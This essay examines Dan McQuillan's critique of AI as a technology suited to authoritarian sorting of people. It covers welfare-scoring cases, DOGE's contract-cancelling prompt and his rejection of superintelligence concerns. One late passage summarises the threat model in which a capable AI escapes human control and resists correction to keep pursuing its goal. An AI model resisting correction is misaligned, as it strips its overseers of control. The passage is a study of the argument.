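# Dan McQuillan's blog and his case for resisting AI

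## Who Dan McQuillan is and what his blog argues

Dan McQuillan is an academic at Goldsmiths, University of London, who writes about the politics of artificial intelligence. His main work is the book *Resisting AI: An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bristol University Press, 2022), and he also posts essays and the texts of talks on his website's blog. In both, he argues that AI is a political technology, meaning that it orders society, so its politics lie in how it works as well as in who uses it. He thinks the way it works suits authoritarian answers to social problems.

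### From particle physics to Critical AI

McQuillan studied physics at Oxford and earned a doctorate in experimental particle physics at Imperial College London, according to *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, Western University's notice for an online talk in March 2026. After leaving the field, according to Goldsmiths, he worked with people who had learning disabilities or mental health problems, made websites with asylum seekers, worked on social innovation camps in Georgia, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, and held digital jobs at Amnesty International and in Britain's National Health Service. His openDemocracy author page gives his title at Amnesty as Director of E-communications. *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*, an August 2022 review by the technology researchers Andrus and tang, also mentions a citizen science project for young people in Kosovo and his part in the protests at the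 2001 G8 summit in Genoa.

Goldsmiths hired him as Lecturer in Creative and Social Computing, and his title is now Senior Lecturer in Critical AI. He also co-leads AI work at the Centre for Sociodigital Futures, which a British public research council funds. He knows the mathematics and has worked inside the kind of institution he writes about. His examples come far more often from welfare offices, borders and hospitals than from research laboratories.

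### The blog and its readers

Many posts began as talks. "The role of the University is to resist AI", which McQuillan (2025) posted on 22 June 2025, is the text of a seminar he gave at Goldsmiths eleven days earlier. He built it around *Tools for Conviviality* by the social critic Ivan Illich, and asked what kind of tool AI is. Other posts are polemics. The most widely read is probably "We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it", of 6 February 2023. In November 2023 he posted "AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism", in which he wrote that "AI is Thatcherism in computational form". The arts and technology magazine HOLO quoted it under the headline *Dan McQuillan Refutes AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism* (2023), which reverses his meaning, since he was asserting the likeness. By July 2025 McQuillan (2025) was also pointing his followers on social media to the post "Questions for Anthropic (or any other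 LLM-pusher)".

Readers mostly find the posts through other people who link to, quote or republish them. On the day the ChatGPT post appeared, Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, linked to it in *We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it*. HOLO also quoted it, and four days later McQuillan's publisher reprinted it. Vice ran a version as well. A subscriber to a mailing list at the Polytechnic University of Turin shared the opening of the seminar text with a link to the rest. The writer Doug Belshaw recounts in *A vector for deciding who is disposable* that a podcast interview led him to the blog, where he found the Thatcherism post. Computer Weekly, a British trade magazine, has interviewed McQuillan and also commissions articles from him. It published *Labour's AI Action Plan* (2025), his attack on the British government's plans for AI, which also circulated by mailing list.

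Most of this audience was already sceptical of AI. For example, the AI Skeptics Reading Group's *Resisting AI week 8* (2026) announced a video call with McQuillan as the group reached the last chapter of his book. But in 2023 he also gave written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models and appeared on *Machine Learning Street Talk*, a podcast with a following among people who build these systems.

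### How the argument developed

The oldest part of McQuillan's case is a 2015 article, "Algorithmic States of Exception". In a state of exception, an authority suspends people's rights without due process. McQuillan's standard example is the American no-fly list, which bars people from flights without telling them why. Two of his remedies are nearly as old and predate his book. The Goldsmiths publication list has "Algorithmic paranoia and the convivial alternative" under 2016 and "People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning" under 2018.

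The word "fascist" became prominent in McQuillan's work in 2019, when he published two book chapters, *Non-Fascist AI* and *The Political Affinities of AI*, and gave a talk on 1 April, *Towards an anti-fascist AI*. He still wanted an AI of some kind, and ended the talk by calling for a technology that "helps raise up whole populations" instead of one that picks out individuals for intervention. His 2022 book brought these arguments together, and the ChatGPT post extended them to language models a few months later. By mid-2023 he had become less hopeful about a better AI, at least under present conditions, and told Computer Weekly that he would "basically write off AI as we currently know it".

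Since 2024 he has called his goal "decomputing", which roughly means less computing at scale and more collective choice about technology. HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quotes an early statement of the idea from a workshop in Malmö in June 2024. The first of his two 2026 preprints, *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), treats AI as a symptom of a political order in breakdown. His diagnosis has changed less over these eleven years than his remedy. In 2019 he was asking for machine learning under different control, and he now asks mainly for less of it.

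### What the technology does

McQuillan's claim is about how AI works, so the workings matter. By AI he means machine learning, the fitting of a mathematical model to past data so that it can classify, predict or generate. In the 2019 talk he starts from the simplest case, a straight line through scattered points. Suppose each point has a horizontal position x and a height y, and the line is y = ax + b. For any choice of a and b, measure how far each point lies above or below the line, square those distances and add them up:

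L(a, b) = Σ (yᵢ − axᵢ − b)²

The loss function, L, measures how far a model's output is from the desired one. Training searches for settings that make L smaller, and the best line is the one that makes it smallest.

A neural network is a much larger model of the same general kind, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Training starts with roughly random weights. The program runs examples through the network, computes the loss, and then works backwards through the layers to find how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, a step called backpropagation. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times. The result is a set of numbers,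 often billions of them, that no one can interpret as reasons.

A network trained to classify typically produces a score. A welfare agency might train one on old cases and use it to give a new claimant a score of 0.83 for "probable fraud". If the agency investigates everyone above 0.8, claimants who score exactly 0.8 lie on the decision boundary between those it investigates and those it leaves alone. People choose what the network should predict, where to set the cut-off and what happens to the claimants who score above it.

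A large language model is a neural network that developers have trained on text. In his republished ChatGPT post, McQuillan (2023) describes the task as guessing missing words, with "The cat sat on the" as his example. Models of the GPT family predict the next word, or piece of a word. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the language model further towards answers that score well. McQuillan calls this stage a "monitoring system" meant to constrain the output, which is slightly inaccurate because the stage changes the weights of the language model itself. Developers now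 also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding.

McQuillan's argument about sorting people also applies to language models, because their users can make them sort as well as write text. In 2025 staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had 30 days to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. McQuillan writes in *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* that they gave the job to an ordinary language model, with written instructions to class contracts for diversity programmes as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel.

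### "I'm not saying AI is fascist"

McQuillan states his view most carefully in Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, where he says, "I'm not saying AI is fascist", but adds that the technology "lends itself to those kinds of solutions". According to the interviewer, he reasons that AI uses correlations in historical data to sort people and assign blame, without regard to causes, and that far-right populism does the same.

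McQuillan argues that AI makes some courses of action easy and others hard, and that the easy ones are authoritarian. He usually calls this "resonance". It is a stronger claim than that fascists could use AI, since they could use many technologies. McQuillan himself mentions that IBM's German subsidiary sold punch-card machines to the Nazis, but few people would conclude from this that punch cards are political. Andrus and tang compare his idea with the political theorist Langdon Winner's view that some technologies are political because of the social arrangements they need, as a nuclear plant needs central administration. In their reading, McQuillan goes further, because he thinks using AI also trains people to see the world as made up of insiders and outsiders.

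He denies that this makes him a determinist. In ResearchPod's *Developing AI for an anti-fascist future*, a 2022 interview, he describes AI as a stack of three things: a kind of computing, the institutions that push it into use, and the assumptions it rests on. He calls the whole stack an apparatus, the philosopher Karen Barad's term for an arrangement of things and practices that helps produce the distinctions it seems only to measure. The definition lets him answer the objection that software does nothing by itself. But counting the institutions as part of AI makes it hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the mathematics and how much from a welfare office that was already harsh.

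He has not always kept to the careful wording. In his essay on DOGE he writes of technologies that are "innately anti-worker, anti-democratic, and racially supremacist", which is much stronger than "lends itself". Goldsmiths' *AI's deep political project revealed in new documentary* reports that, at the premiere of a documentary about AI and eugenics, he said the problem is "AI itself, as it is being built and deployed", where the second half partly qualifies the first. The Computer Weekly version seems the fairest to test, because there he was deliberately distinguishing a tendency from an essence, and his arguments, if they work, support only the claim about a tendency.

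### What he means by fascism

McQuillan uses the word "fascism" in both a narrow and a wide sense, and he shifts between them. The narrow sense is the familiar one, which refers to political regimes and movements. In *Non-Fascist AI* he writes of governments that seek "national rebirth through rationalized ethnocentrism", and of a populism that turns social problems into a question of which people to exclude because of their innate traits.

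The wide sense comes from Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. She saw thoughtlessness in him, which McQuillan explains as an inability to question instructions or reflect on consequences, together with a belief that one is carrying out a correct ordering. He argues that AI produces this thoughtlessness in the officials who rely on it, and he calls it "everyday fascist thinking" even where no far-right party is close to power. His view of history connects the two senses. He told Computer Weekly that fascism grows out of liberal states. The Nazis, he said, learned from American segregation laws and from the concentration camps of the Spanish and British empires, and they reached office through elections. On this view, people who think of themselves as responsible citizens are more of a danger than the SS. His view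 of history is also why he expects little from government regulation of AI.

Milan Stürmer and Mark Carrigan, who reviewed the book for the LSE (2023), admire much of it but find the link between fascism and AI "more tenuous". They say McQuillan rarely gets beyond the older antifascist critique of bureaucracy. This is a good objection to the wide sense, because bureaucrats can be thoughtless without AI, as Eichmann was. McQuillan could accept that, since he describes his own analysis as one of "radical continuity", but he would then need to explain what machine learning adds to bureaucracy. In 2019 he answered that it adds speed and scale, and conceals choices that people used to recognise as political.

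His later phrase "fascistic solutionism" means using technical fixes for social crises in ways that serve far-right politics, and he applies it to DOGE. McQuillan (2025) says he wrote the book to help prevent this kind of convergence between the far right and the technology industry.

### More than a complaint about bias

Most public criticism of AI in government concerns bias, where a system learns from skewed records and then wrongly flags, say, more black claimants than white ones. McQuillan calls this "a pretty core problem" in the ResearchPod interview, but his main objection, made in the 2019 talk, is that such a system imposes "a single idea of what is for the best" and ranks people as deserving or undeserving by it. He says people usually object to the false positives, the cases the system gets wrong, and that cleaner data would not fix the deeper problem.

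McQuillan objects to more than bias. Even if the welfare agency's engineers repaired the model until it made mistakes equally often for every ethnic group, he would object that the agency was still treating a shortage of money as a matter of finding the wrong sort of claimant. He would also object that the model leaves out whatever the claimants have in common, such as low wages or bad housing, because shared conditions can't help distinguish one claimant from another. Andrus, who spent two and a half years at the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body that promotes responsible AI, had felt the lack of an argument like this. Work on AI ethics there often felt like whack-a-mole, with each harm treated as a separate fault to repair, and most of it didn't address whether unaccountable companies should be building sorting machines at all.

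## How he gets from the mathematics of AI to authoritarian politics

McQuillan spreads this argument over his book, several essays and the blog. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Training a model means minimising a loss function over past data.
2. The trained model draws decision boundaries, and if the data describe people, it sorts people.
3. Officials treat the resulting correlations as facts about individuals, and because nobody can read the model's reasons, nobody can dispute the decision.
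4. Institutions that are short of money use the sorting to ration help, so some people lose rights without due process.
5. In a deep enough crisis, this machinery serves far-right politics.

McQuillan argues from the mathematics of AI to conclusions about institutions. Most of his evidence concerns the institutions, so his argument depends heavily on whether those conclusions follow from the mathematics.

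### From a loss function to sorted people

His fullest technical account is in *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid* (McQuillan, 2021). He says statisticians try to work out how variables are related and how wrong their estimates might be, while machine learning practitioners only want predictions that hold up on new data. To get those predictions, engineers have to express the goal as a number. "Families that cope" isn't a number, so they pick a proxy, such as whether an investigator once recorded fraud. They also turn every attribute of a person into a number, which lets the training process trade off rent arrears against missed appointments. McQuillan compares this with money, which also makes unlike things exchangeable.

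Most of this is right, and the point about proxies is important. An agency's fraud records include only the fraud it found in the places it looked. But McQuillan's further claim that AI promotes "a market-friendly and mathematised utilitarianism" doesn't follow. The loss in a fraud model measures the gap between predictions and records. It doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse for anyone, and an agency could use the same model to choose whom to help with their paperwork. People make the value judgments when they pick the target and decide what to do with the score.

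The boundaries come from the last layer of the network. In a typical classifier, that layer turns raw scores z into numbers that behave like probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With raw scores of 2.0 for "fraud" and 0.5 for "honest", the outputs are about 0.82 and 0.18. They always add up to one, even for a claimant unlike anyone in the training data. McQuillan writes in *Deep Bureaucracy and Autonomist AI*, "There will always be a predicted output, however poor the correlations". This is true of the standard design, though engineers can add a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person.

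He adds that the model treats people as alike when their numbers are close together, and he calls this the logic of "statistical segregation". In the 2021 chapter, McQuillan calls AI "a racist technology", in the sense that it segregates. But he concedes in the same chapter that ranking the likely failures of an engineering system doesn't seem problematic. The mathematics is the same whether the data describes bridges or benefit claimants, so drawing boundaries can't be enough to cause the harm. Harm also requires an institution with power over the people it sorts, and even then the sorting can help them. For example, a hospital that uses a classifier to pick out scans for a second look gives more care to the patients it flags.

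Some of his transitions rely on words that have both a technical and a political meaning, such as "distance", "discrimination" and "minimisation". For example, he writes that algorithmic welfare is "a minimization not just of the loss function but of dignity". This pun doesn't explain how minimising a loss function would reduce anyone's dignity. Stürmer and Carrigan call his explanations of machine learning "brilliantly clear" but see "a disconnect" between the technical material and the political analysis, and they are right about passages like this one.

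He gets a better connection from Karen Barad. She takes the physicist Niels Bohr's view that a quantum object has definite properties only within a particular experimental arrangement and extends it to social institutions. In *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, McQuillan (2023) concludes that AI "helps to produce the world that it claims to represent". His clearest example is risk assessment in American criminal justice. A high score contributes to a prison sentence, prison weakens family ties and makes work harder to find, and the person becomes more likely to reoffend, as the score predicted. This is plausible and testable, but it doesn't depend on Bohr being right about physics. The loop doesn't need machine learning either, since American parole boards were using paper scoring sheets decades before anyone trained a neural network.

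### From a score to an accusation

McQuillan says that a pattern across many people doesn't settle anything about one of them. Suppose, in an invented example, that an agency pays benefits to 10,000 people, 200 of whom are committing fraud. If its model catches 80% of the fraudulent claimants and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones, it will flag 160 fraudulent claimants and 980 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
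|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 people flagged, 980 (86%) are honest. There are 49 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, so even a model whose error rates sound tolerable flags far more honest people than fraudulent ones. A flagged claimant is still seven times as likely as an average one to be committing fraud (14% against 2%). That might justify looking at the file, but it is far from enough to justify stopping a payment.

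A human screener with the same error rates would flag the same number of honest people, so the problem isn't specific to AI. The agency could also set a stricter threshold. If this caught only half the fraud but wrongly flagged just 1% of honest claimants, the agency would flag 198 people, about half of them honest, and miss 100 fraudulent claimants instead of 40. Someone has to choose between these outcomes, and part of McQuillan's complaint is that the choice then looks technical.

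False positives are not McQuillan's main objection. Even a model that flagged the 200 and nobody else would weaken only his claim that officials mistake correlations for facts, and would leave his argument about rationing unaffected.

McQuillan's best real example of the mistake is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022) reports that it has counted prescriptions for sick pets as their owners', because vets write them in the owner's name, and that hospitals and doctors have refused painkillers to people with conditions such as endometriosis. NarxCare has also used past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction. Many states require doctors to consult such databases, and the system also analyses doctors' prescribing, so a doctor who doubts a score has a reason to go along with it. McQuillan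 uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "epistemic injustice" to describe how the patient's account counts for less than the score.

He also describes software from Airbnb that rates guests for traits such as narcissism and "Machiavellianism". This example is weaker because the list of traits comes from a patent, and companies patent many things they never use.

McQuillan expects officials to fall into "thoughtlessness", a term he takes from Arendt, because they can't argue with a judgement that is opaque and looks empirical. He doesn't think a human in the loop will help, since in the 2019 talk he predicts that this person will give way to "the self-interested institution-in-the-loop". The NarxCare rules fit that prediction. He gives no measurements, though an agency could easily collect them by counting how often its staff overrule the score and recording what happens to those who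 do.

McQuillan tends to conflate the opacity of a network whose millions of weights nobody can interpret with the opacity of an institution that won't explain itself. Law can do something about the second. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), a media scholar who admires the book, disputes its dismissal of the European Union's data protection law. He points out that Meta held back its Threads platform from the EU in 2023, which he attributes largely to fear of lawsuits. McQuillan's general distrust of regulation makes it easy for him to overlook such examples.

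### What the welfare cases are cases of

McQuillan thinks governments adopted AI when they did because of austerity. After the 2008 financial crash, public services had to meet rising demand with less money, and a system that ranks claimants is supposed to get more out of the same budget. He calls these methods "forms of rationing".

The blog post "AI as Algorithmic Thatcherism", which Belshaw reproduces at length, makes the argument for a general audience. McQuillan writes that very few companies can afford to train large language models, so a government that brings them into schools and hospitals is indirectly privatising those services. He says the aim is to "plug the gaps with AI" where there should be staff. He also warned that a Labour government would probably promote AI instead of restraining it, as it did after the party won the 2024 election. He cites "case after case, from Australia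 to the Netherlands" as evidence of what "unleashing machine learning in welfare systems" does to the poor.

The fault in the Australian case, known as Robodebt, lay in simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. A woman who earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the second half, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including while she was claiming benefits. The government would then demand money back unless she could prove otherwise. In a 2019 court case, it conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

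The Dutch cases are mixed evidence for his argument. SyRI combined government databases to list people suspected of benefit or housing fraud. McQuillan says it compared people with profiles of earlier fraud, that officials applied it only in poor neighbourhoods, and that an analyst set the local "risk range". The government kept the risk model secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it learned from data, and a court in The Hague stopped the system in 2020. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority did use a model that learned from past applications, and for years one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. But much of the ruin came from people applying a rule that made families repay a whole year's benefit over small errors.

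Rotterdam is the case that best fits his argument. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined it in its 2023 series "Suspicion Machines", which McQuillan links to in his essay of that June. The city scored welfare recipients to decide whom to investigate, using a model trained on earlier investigations with more than 300 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective judgements. The model was a large collection of decision trees, which is machine learning, but of a much older kind than deep learning.

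The cases are therefore evidence against automated bureaucracy in general more than against neural networks. McQuillan acknowledges this in the introduction to *Resisting AI*, where he says that some of his case studies are "precursor algorithmic systems" and not machine learning, and that he includes them to catch dangerous tendencies early. In the bureaucracy essay, he calls many welfare algorithms "clumsy codifications of existing bureaucratic assumptions". The blog post omits this qualification, and its claim about Australia is wrong.

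Reviewers have responded differently to McQuillan's broad definition of AI. Andrus and tang praise the book for offering a comprehensive theory of why AI hurts people. They also count a "simple automated decision-making tool" as AI, and put Australia's Robodebt debts first on their list of harms. The theory covers so much partly because the definition is so broad. Cabello Fernández-Delgado finds the book coherent and "almost encyclopedic", but wonders whether critics should abandon the term "artificial intelligence" as misleading and aim at the technological elite instead. He has a point if the argument includes systems as simple as Robodebt.

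McQuillan could reply, although he hasn't put it this way, that Robodebt shows what a welfare agency does once it can make accusations with little effort. Machine learning makes accusations even easier to produce and harder to understand, so we should expect it to do at least as much harm as the simple systems did. This is a reasonable inference about institutions but a less secure prediction about software, because a model trained on people's real fortnightly earnings might have made far fewer false accusations than the averaging did.

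It is also doubtful that these were "states of exception". The idea comes from the Nazi jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that the sovereign may suspend the law in an emergency, and from the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who wrote about measures that have the force of law without being law. Agamben's description fits a Robodebt letter quite well at the time it arrived, since the state was demanding money with no legal basis. But the law still applied, and courts in Australia and the Netherlands eventually enforced it. McQuillan does say "partial" states of exception, and the fact that the law still applied may have been little comfort to someone who went without money for two years.

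### Disposability and crisis

McQuillan draws on Achille Mbembe's idea of necropolitics, power that decides how some may live and how some must die. "To put it crudely", he writes in the 2023 essay, "AI can decide which humans are disposable." He is thinking more of organised neglect than of killing. Institutions withhold housing or treatment, which causes preventable harm, and the people harmed then seem to have been unfit all along.

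McQuillan's evidence comes mainly from the Covid-19 pandemic. He reports that British guidelines in the first wave classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail", which put them lower in the queue for ventilators, and that some doctors sent blanket do-not-resuscitate notices to disabled people. People made these decisions without AI. He also reports that hundreds of AI tools built to help with Covid-19 made no real difference. The pandemic therefore supports his view of what the British state was willing to do, but his account of what AI would add is a forecast.

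Van Toorn and Soldatić (2024), in *Disablism, racism and the spectre of eugenics in digital welfare*, cite McQuillan's book and examine systems in use in child welfare, immigration and disability benefits. They argue that automated decisions there maintain divisions first drawn by eugenic race science, and that earlier research had paid too little attention to disability. This helps McQuillan's case more than his own frequent reminder that the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed correlation and regression. Medical researchers use the same mathematics to find out which drugs save lives, so its effects today have to be judged from current uses, such as how a benefits office classifies disabled people, rather than from its origin.

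The last step is from neglect to fascism. In the book's introduction, McQuillan says fascism becomes a serious force when a crisis seems beyond the capacity of the existing system and elites decide to use fascists to protect their position. He argues that AI contributes by making certain responses to the crisis feel normal, a drift he calls "fascization". He draws on the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who argued that fascism exists in small everyday habits, or "microfascisms", before any party organises it. McQuillan says AI "concentrates and condenses" these. That claim is hard to disprove, because almost any petty exclusion could count as a microfascism.

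McQuillan makes the argument more concretely in his 2019 essay. Following Agamben, he describes the fascist states of the 1930s as dual states, in which a second set of structures developed alongside the constitution. If a liberal government builds systems that can cut people off without a hearing, a far-right successor inherits them and needs no new law to use them. This is a good argument, and a liberal who rejects everything he says about neural networks could accept it. It applies to any administrative system that escapes legal control, whatever software it uses.

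Stürmer and Carrigan draw another possibility from the book's remark that AI amplifies social contradictions which fascism "will claim to solve". On this reading, fascists needn't use AI at all, because they can benefit from the anger people feel as it makes their lives more precarious. The reviewers think this is McQuillan's most original suggestion about fascism and regret that he didn't develop it.

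### DOGE and the "munchable" contracts

By 2025 McQuillan thought the authoritarian turn his book described had come. The main example in his essay on DOGE is a language model that marked Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as "munchable".

The original reporting confirms much of his account. According to ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025), Sahil Lavingia, the staff member who built the tool, had no medical experience. He told reporters, "I'm sure mistakes were made." One expert called AI "absolutely the wrong tool for this." ProPublica found that the tool marked an internet service contract for cancellation because its instructions were unclear and conflicting.

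McQuillan leaves out Lavingia's statement that no contract ended "without human review". Lavingia told ProPublica that he handed over a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that others decided what to cancel. He was defending his own work, so his account deserves limited weight. Many VA employees said the process was so opaque that they couldn't see who made the final decisions, and a lawyer at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the department's "stonewalling" left no grounds for confidence in the checks. Still, the model produced a list for people to act on, and McQuillan's readers could easily think that it cancelled the contracts itself.

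McQuillan also shortens the prompt when he quotes it. In the version the Orlando Advocate reprinted from ProPublica, the exemption covers electronic medical records and "healthcare IT infrastructure directly supporting patient care". His quotation starts at "infrastructure", which makes a narrow exemption for computer systems look broad.

Of the five steps, thoughtlessness fits the episode very well. Someone who didn't understand the contracts could sort them at great speed, and busy officials had a ranked list to follow. The mathematical steps fit badly. The model sorted contracts, not people, and nobody had trained it on past cancellations. Lavingia published the prompt, which set out in plain English what to keep and what to cut. The hidden part was the human decision afterwards. The hostility to diversity programmes came from the instructions, and changing a sentence would have made the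 same model protect those programmes.

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, wrote in his review of *Resisting AI* that the real enemy is "the structures of power and violence that now wield this technology". DOGE looks like a good example of this. McQuillan would answer that Schneider is separating the technology from the institution that uses it, while his own idea of an apparatus deliberately includes both. He has also written that who gets to set up the AI is "a crucial question of power". But if the politics comes from the institution, McQuillan still has to explain why this technology favours one kind of politics over another.

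The best answer open to him is an argument about prices, though he hasn't made it in this form. Machine learning makes it cheap to tell people apart, but does little to make housing or drug treatment cheaper. An agency with a shrinking budget will therefore buy more systems for sorting people, even if nobody who works there holds authoritarian views, and those systems will then be available to whoever wins the next election. This would explain the tendency without relying on a play on the word "distance", and it would also cover Robodebt, as an early and crude way to accuse people cheaply. He comes close to this argument in the 2021 chapter, where he asks why a government would pay for models that predict which parents will abuse their children when it could spend the money on reducing poverty and treating drug addiction.

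Easy prediction could also help an agency find people who aren't claiming what it owes them, so the answer depends on how many of the scoring systems agencies buy are used to find fraud and how many are used to find unmet need. We can't estimate those numbers from McQuillan's cases, because he chose them for the harm they did.

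## Why he rejects superintelligence and longtermism

McQuillan thinks the danger from AI is in benefits offices and workplaces, and that warnings about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, misdirect the public. He often gives his reasons together, sometimes in a single paragraph. He says that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, and that deep learning isn't leading to superintelligence. He also says that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms, and that the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, comes from IQ testing and eugenics. The evidence for each claim is different, so someone could accept everything he says about the history of IQ tests and still think superintelligence is close.

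### A "bullshit generator"

In the ChatGPT post, McQuillan calls the model a "bullshit generator" and says it "has no idea about anything at all". Its developers trained it to produce likely text, so a sentence that makes sense shows only that the reader found it plausible. In his June 2023 essay, McQuillan adds that the output isn't based on "a model of causal relations and real meanings".

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make the argument more carefully in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that a liar misrepresents the facts, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that bullshit "need not be false". On this view, even a model that is usually right can be a bullshitter, because it is indifferent to whether it is right. Routledge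 replies in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that people need concepts for specific kinds of bad output, "not blanket moral judgements".

Frankfurt's definition of bullshit doesn't support McQuillan's claim that hallucinations are "inevitable". If correct answers can still be bullshit, then calling a model's output bullshit doesn't help predict how often the model will be wrong. McQuillan's account of training is also out of date, because developers no longer train models only to produce likely text.

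### The Riemann hypothesis and superintelligence

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem was the right one, then ran the proof through several separately written checkers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files himself and found no errors.

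Lean only accepts or rejects a step in a proof. It doesn't suggest the next one, and blind guessing would never put together a proof of that length. So a defender of McQuillan can't explain the result by saying that Claude guessed and Lean supplied the truth. McQuillan's claim is now false if "understanding" means whatever someone needs to find deep new mathematics. He may still be right if it means something inner, such as experience or a felt grasp of meaning, but then a lack of understanding doesn't limit what a model can do.

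The role of the checker supports his case better. Mathematicians trust this proof before they fully understand it because Lean will reject an invalid step. (Rubinstein's draft explanation runs to 265 pages and leaves thirteen steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language.) Nothing comparable will catch a false accusation of benefit fraud, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a welfare agency can rely on the same model.

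McQuillan discusses superintelligence very briefly in his 2023 essay. He writes that deep learning "isn't on the way" there, and that people who think otherwise mistake AI for cognition and the mind for a computer. This argument doesn't address the usual definition, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, so a system could qualify without having a mind.

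Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagines an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, called the solution the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". It came much sooner than experts expected; the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

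Williams also gives the best reason for doubt: the skill might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model might settle a famous conjecture and still struggle to plan a wedding. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives some support to McQuillan's remark about causal relations. In its tasks, AI agents propose the mechanism behind a set of scientific observations. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.7 points below a reference answer on easy tasks and 32.1 below on hard ones. That is a real weakness, but developers have closed many such gaps in scores. McQuillan could reasonably say that nobody has shown deep learning will reach superintelligence, but he isn't justified in saying that it won't.

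He also accepts part of the argument he rejects. As Swoboda and colleagues set it out, the case that an AI could escape human control starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want, which can lead a system to pursue its stated goal with results nobody intended. McQuillan makes the same observation about much weaker systems when he complains that engineers building welfare models replace "families that cope" with a number that stands in for it. The later steps, in which a capable system resists correction because correction would interfere with its goal, are more disputable, and he doesn't discuss them. He also doesn't discuss misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen, which wouldn't require superintelligence.

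### "AI realism" and speculative benefits

McQuillan uses the term "AI realism" for the belief that AI is here to stay and everyone must learn to live with it. He regards this as a kind of hopelessness. He also wants commentators to stop adding that AI could do good, because the benefits "are still speculative while the harms have been empirically demonstrated".

This claim was too strong even in 2023. Biologists were already widely using AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A definition of AI broad enough to include the set of decision trees that did harm in Rotterdam must also include AlphaFold and its benefits.

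There is now much broader evidence that AI benefits science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of 637 scientists. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they saved almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a heavy demand for checking. Hall (2026) notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less at the laboratory bench.

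McQuillan also argues that a language model becomes more harmful as it improves, because its errors get harder to spot. Suppose an early model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and its users catch half of the errors, so five get through. A later model gets only two wrong, but its users have stopped checking and catch neither. Each answer is less likely to contain an uncaught error, but if people ask ten times as many questions, 20 errors get through instead of five. His argument therefore holds only if use grows faster than the rate of uncaught errors falls, which is possible.

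*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) gives a small example of people falling behind in checking AI output. Three research teams logged 33 interactions with AI assistants. They accepted one output, modified five and recorded no decision on the other 27. All three teams complained that they couldn't keep up with the material. The missing records don't prove that nobody read the output, but officials with many cases to review might have the same problem keeping up.

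McQuillan would do better to say that the benefits and the harms fall on different people. Saving seven hours in a laboratory doesn't help a claimant whose payments have stopped. That argument doesn't require the benefits to be speculative, and neither does his rejection of AI realism, since societies can decline technologies that work, as some countries have done with nuclear power.

### Which of his politics need AI to fail

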